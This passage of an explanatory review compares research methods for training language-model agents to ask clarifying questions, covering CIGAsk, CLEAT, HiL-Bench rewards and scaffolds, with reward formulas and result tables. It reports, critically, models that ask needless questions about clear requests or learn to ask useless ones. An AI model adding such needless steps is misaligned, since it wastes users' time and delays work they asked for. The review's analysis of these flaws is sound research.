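To fix this, Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated how the conversation would continue after each reply and based the preference on the result. A clarifying question can then rank above an immediate answer, because the simulated user's reply leads to a better answer a turn later. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri and colleagues (2024) selected the model's own questions that made a good, personalized response more likely and trained the model on them. *CollabLLM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) included later turns of the conversation in the reward for a reply.

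These methods credit a question for what follows it, but the credit can be misplaced. Li and colleagues note that STaR-GATE scores a conversation by its outcome, without identifying which question brought out the missing fact. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, add that a good result after a question doesn't prove that the question helped, since the agent might have succeeded anyway. When they adapted CollabLLM to a small model, the model's decisions about whether to ask were correct for 67.9% of instructions, compared with 65.7% before any training. Most of the 2026 methods try to assign credit more accurately.

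### Rewarding each question that finds a gap

Trinh and colleagues started from Ask-F1, their measure of the precision and recall of an agent's questions on HiL-Bench. Ask-F1 gives a single number at the end of a long task, which tells the model little about which questions were good. They therefore split it into a reward for each question and a final reward for coverage:

r(q) = +0.3 if q targets a hidden gap, and −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a resolved one

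r_end = gaps found / all gaps

R = Σ r(q) + r_end

If an agent finds three of a task's four gaps with five questions, its reward is 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45. An agent that asks nothing gets 0. The agent that found four of five gaps by asking 50 questions would get 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 4/5 = −2.6. The reward does not include anything for solving the task.

With this reward, Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, separately on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks. On 30 new tasks of the same kind, the precision and recall of the model's questions improved, and it solved more tasks even though the reward did not include task success. The model trained on database tasks also asked better questions about software tasks, and vice versa, but these gains were smaller.

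Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone, not just tricks for one kind of task. They may be right, but every task had missing information, so a general habit of asking more would also carry over to other kinds of task. The tests are also small. With 30 tasks, one extra success raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

### Rewarding what the reply reveals

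Trinh and colleagues' reward requires a list of every gap. Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, instead checks whether the user's reply makes the right answer easier to predict. In one of their examples, a user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, so the right answer is 73,260.

The model asks something, and a simulated user who knows the intended meaning replies. A second model, which stays unchanged throughout training, then estimates the probability of the right answer *y* twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once with the reply deleted. The difference is the *counterfactual information gain*:

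IG = log P(y | conversation with the reply) − log P(y | conversation without it)

If the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.9, the gain is log(0.9/0.4), or about 0.81. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.24. When an untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?", the user just repeated the request. Such a reply leaves the probability unchanged, so the reward is zero.

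This teaches the model *what* to ask. For *when* to ask, CIGAsk adds a signed reward at the end, based on a label that marks each request as ambiguous or clear:

| Request | The model asked | The model answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The model also earns a score between 0 and 1 for its final answer, according to how many words it shares with the right one. Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. The test was 1,952 questions about financial tables and text, with a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters:

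| Reward used in training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Final answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer and signed reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The signed reward does the most to make the model ask, and the information gain makes the model's answers more accurate after it asks. Without the signed reward, the model also mishandled about twice as large a share of its questions, for instance by answering them itself without waiting for the user.

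Asking for clarification on 26% of clear requests is a lot when most requests are clear, though Li and colleagues describe the full method as strongly selective. Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so about six in ten of the conversations in which the model asked something would have started from a clear request. The same training worked much better on another model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. When it asked, the request would have been clear about one time in six. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference between the models could be luck.

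### A helper that only asks questions

Deng and colleagues (ICML 2026) train a small helper to ask questions on the agent's behalf, without changing the agent itself. After each of the agent's tool calls, the helper reads the result and decides whether to ask the user a question.

Its reward also measures a change in probability, but of the user's whole goal instead of a short answer. The goal is a text of *L* tokens, g₁ to g_L. If *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* the question and *A* the reply, the reward is

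R = (1/L) Σ log P(gⱼ | x, Q, A, earlier tokens) − (1/L) Σ log P(gⱼ | x, earlier tokens)

Dividing by L keeps long goals from counting more than short ones. If the helper doesn't ask, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero. The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15 after 200 training steps. At that point, a typical exchange made each token of the goal about 16% more likely.

The helper had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained only on retail tasks. Deng and colleagues tested it with five agents on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. On average, success rose from 23.6% to 27.0%, and conversations grew by only 0.3 steps. (The paper gives 27.3% and a gain of 3.7 points, but its figures for the five agents average to 27.0% and 3.4 points.) When a model with 8 billion parameters took the same role without this training, it asked about twice as many questions and slightly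 lowered the success rate.

These gains are small, though at least one agent had little to gain. Qwen3-8B completed 15.4% of tasks from vague requests and only 18.0% when it had the user's full intentions from the start, which means most of its failures had causes other than vagueness. With the helper it completed 17.8%, so the questions made up nearly all of the difference.

Deng and colleagues use the model being trained to estimate the probabilities, so that the reward reflects the model's own uncertainty. Li and colleagues argue that such a reward drifts as the model changes. When they tried it in CIGAsk, the share of ambiguous questions the model asked about fell from 87.3% to 23.3%, and its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. Deng and colleagues, however, saw the reward rise steadily with no sign of collapse. The danger evidently depends on the rest of the set-up, but a scorer that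 stays fixed during training looks safer.

### Comparing asking with carrying on

A reply can reveal a lot about the user without improving the result. Huang and colleagues give the example of two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would be informative but useless, while asking about a deadline could settle the choice. Their method, CLEAT, therefore measures what a question does to the final result. It defines the value of asking about *z* at point *h* in a task as

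g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

V(h) is the average score if the agent carries on in its own way, which may include asking something later. Q(h, z) is the average score if it first asks about z and then carries on.

To estimate g, CLEAT runs the task five times from the same point, with the same simulated user and hidden goal. The agent continues without an answer in two runs, gets the answer to the most promising question in two more, and gets the answer to another candidate question in the fifth. A question's estimated value is the average score with its answer minus the average score without an answer.

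In the photo folder example, a run scores 1 if the agent moves the right photos and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's best guess is that the user wants the photos from 2019. If the simulated user wants the blurry photos instead, runs where the agent asks score 1 and runs where it doesn't score 0, so the question is worth 1. If the user does want the photos from 2019, all runs score 1 and the question is worth 0. Averaged over many users, the question is worth 0.375, which is the agent's chance of guessing wrong.

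This is the value of information for the agent as it actually behaves. An agent that ignores the reply gains nothing from even a good question. The value also changes during training, as the agent gets better at using replies and at managing without them. CLEAT therefore keeps measuring it. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the estimates after the first round, average scores on six tests fell by between 1.3 and 6.7 points. The runs also train both the agent and a small *controller* that predicts g. In use, the controller makes the agent ask only if the predicted value is above zero.

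IN3 is a test that mixes vague and complete instructions. After training with CLEAT, a model with 4 billion parameters made the right choice about whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, up from 65.74%. It asked about 85.6% of the vague ones, which is above its overall score, so it must have asked needlessly about more than 16% of the complete ones. An agent that always asked would score the share of instructions that are vague, so 83.95% is a good result only if that share is clearly lower.

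An agent can also ask and still not learn everything it needs. After training, the model recovered 67.6% of the missing details on IN3, weighted by importance, up from 54.3%. On AskMind, a test in which each request lacks something essential, it resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of tasks. One task it solved was a modular arithmetic problem with the modulus removed. The model asked for the modulus, learned that it was 23, and found the answer, while models trained with two other methods assumed a modulus without asking.

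CLEAT had the highest average score on all ten of the main tests, though Huang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. When they used information gain instead of predicted value to choose which questions to try in training, success on a set of airline tasks fell from 35.0% to 23.3%, below the 26.7% reached with neither kind of guidance. On most of the other tests, information gain was better than no guidance but worse than predicted value.

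### Changing the scaffold instead

Most developers who build agents can't retrain the model, but they can change how they use it. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) assign finding missing information and writing code to separate agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement solved 69.4% of vague versions of real software problems, while a single agent solved 61.2%. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

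A separate search for gaps plausibly helps, because a single agent has to notice what it doesn't know while trying to get the code to work. However, *CONTRA* counts this approach among the methods that often miss necessary questions. Its own method collects many possible questions, then filters them for ones whose answers would change how the program behaves. With a limit of five questions, it had the best balance of precision and recall for all four coding agents tested, ahead of *Ask or Assume?*.

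In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has a single agent report two numbers at each step. One is its confidence in the next action, and the other is its doubt about the request, from 0 when the request is complete to 1 when critical details are missing. Existing methods ask for one confidence score, which can be low because the request is vague or because the task is hard, and only vagueness is a reason to ask the user. Matsnev instructs the agent to ask when its doubt about the request reaches 0.5.

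Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, with details removed from half the tasks. On the household tasks, the average F1 score for spotting vague requests was 0.68. That was 73% higher than with a single confidence score, but an agent that asked about every request would score 0.67. Always asking does well on F1 because it misses no vague requests, even though it is right only half the time. On the shopping tasks, the average F1 score was only 0.46. The models' accuracy was about 68% on the household tasks, compared with 50% for always asking, and about 49% on the shopping tasks.

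The extra reporting may also have distracted the agents. Across five sets of tasks, they succeeded 27.0% of the time when they reported two scores and 28.6% when they reported one. Matsnev found runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning debating whether the request was complete and then chose its action with little thought. The drop is small enough to be chance, but if it is real, it is another reason to have a separate agent look for gaps in the request, as Edwards and Schuster do.

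### What each method needs to know

The training methods all need facts that an agent in real use doesn't have:

| Method | What it needs in advance | How it treats the user's time |
|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench training | A list of the gaps in every task | Subtracts 0.1 for each idle question |
| CIGAsk | The right answer, a label for ambiguity, a simulated user | Subtracts 0.3 for asking about a clear request |
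| Information-gain helper | The user's full goal, a strict simulated user | No charge |
| CLEAT | A scored task it can replay, a simulated user with a known goal | Has a charge for questions, usually set to zero |
| Separate agents or two scores | No training data | No charge in the method itself |

Lists of gaps take the most work to make. Trinh and colleagues put each task through five or six rounds of human review. Right answers are easier to get, because many datasets already include them, but they limit CIGAsk to requests that have a definite answer. CLEAT can handle open-ended tasks as long as a program can score the result. It also has to restart the same task from the same point several times, which is easy in a simulation but close to impossible with a live user.

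People also have to decide which requests count as ambiguous, and Li and colleagues warn that models may learn those judgements. A request that looks vague to an annotator may be clear to people who usually write that way. A model trained on the annotator's labels could ask those people too many questions.

The quality of the simulated user matters even if the labels are good. Li and colleagues repeated CIGAsk's training with a smaller model playing the user. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, only one of its replies matched the user's intended meaning. The model trained with it learned to ask less because the answers were useless. It asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous questions, down from 87.3%.

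A simulated user can be too helpful as well. Deng and colleagues found that if it reveals the goal after any question, the helper can collect the reward without learning to ask anything specific. They therefore used a strict user that gives information only when asked a specific, relevant question. But a helper trained this way has no reason to ask an open question such as "What are you sorting these for?"

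### How a reward can teach needless questions or silence

A reward sets a threshold for asking, whether or not its designers chose one. On a HiL-Bench task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap earns 0.3 directly and 0.25 in coverage, while a miss loses 0.1. If p is the chance of a hit, asking pays when

0.55p > 0.1(1 − p)

or when p is above about 15%. An agent that finds all four gaps along with 20 idle questions still earns 0.2, more than an agent that says nothing. The small penalty encourages a model to try questions early in training, when most of them miss, but it also tolerates a great deal of asking later. Adding complete requests to the training tasks would be a simple improvement, since every question about one would lose 0.1.

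Under CIGAsk's signed reward, asking is better than answering directly when p, the chance that the request is ambiguous, is above one third. Asking earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) on average, and answering directly earns −0.3p. If the reward also gave 0.3 for answering a clear request directly, the threshold would be one half. The information gain and the better final answer make asking more attractive still, which may partly explain why the Qwen model asked about so many clear requests.

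Making the signed reward larger doesn't move this threshold, because the size cancels out. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With a signed reward of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the model asked about fewer requests of both kinds (78.9% of ambiguous ones and 18.8% of clear ones). A developer who wants fewer needless questions can instead change the balance between the four cases, for example by penalizing a question about a clear request more than silence about an ambiguous one.

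A reward for asking can also produce useless questions. Li and colleagues trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model with the signed reward but without the information gain. It learned to ask about as often as the version with the full reward, but its answers after asking scored close to zero. The signed reward had rewarded it for asking any question, regardless of the reply.

### Does any method price the user's time or the stakes?

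CLEAT has a place for the user's time in its formula. The value of a run is its task score *R* minus a cost *c* for each question:

U = R − Σ c(z)

But Huang and colleagues set c to zero unless the test specifies a cost. When c is zero, the agent should ask whenever it expects any benefit, even if the answer would save the user only two seconds. Some of the tests limit the number of turns, so a question can leave fewer turns for work, but this limit doesn't measure how much the question bothers the user. SGP, an earlier method by Berant and colleagues (2025), does let developers steer how readily a model asks by changing a cost coefficient, according to Li and colleagues.

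None of these rewards reflects how much harm a wrong guess could do. Moving the wrong photos and deleting the wrong photos both count as a failed task. Training on such scores doesn't teach a model to treat the two errors differently, which may be one cause of the indifference to danger that Ji and colleagues measured in coding agents.

CLEAT could account for both if its scores were in minutes of the user's time. After one example, and subtracting one minute for the question, asking about *moving* the photos would be worth −0.25 minutes and asking about *deleting* them would be worth 186.5 minutes. The formula wouldn't have to change, but someone would have to assign a number to the harm in every training task.

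Rare disasters would still be hard to learn from. After three examples, the agent's guess about which photos to delete is wrong only 2.3% of the time, but asking is still worthwhile. CLEAT collects 16 situations before each update. If all 16 were of this kind, about two thirds of batches would contain no wrong guesses, and in those batches asking would appear only to waste a minute. The model would have to learn the value of asking from the occasional batch that included a disaster, and such batches would be even rarer in a realistic mix of tasks. Developers can instead have the scaffold require confirmation before every permanent deletion.
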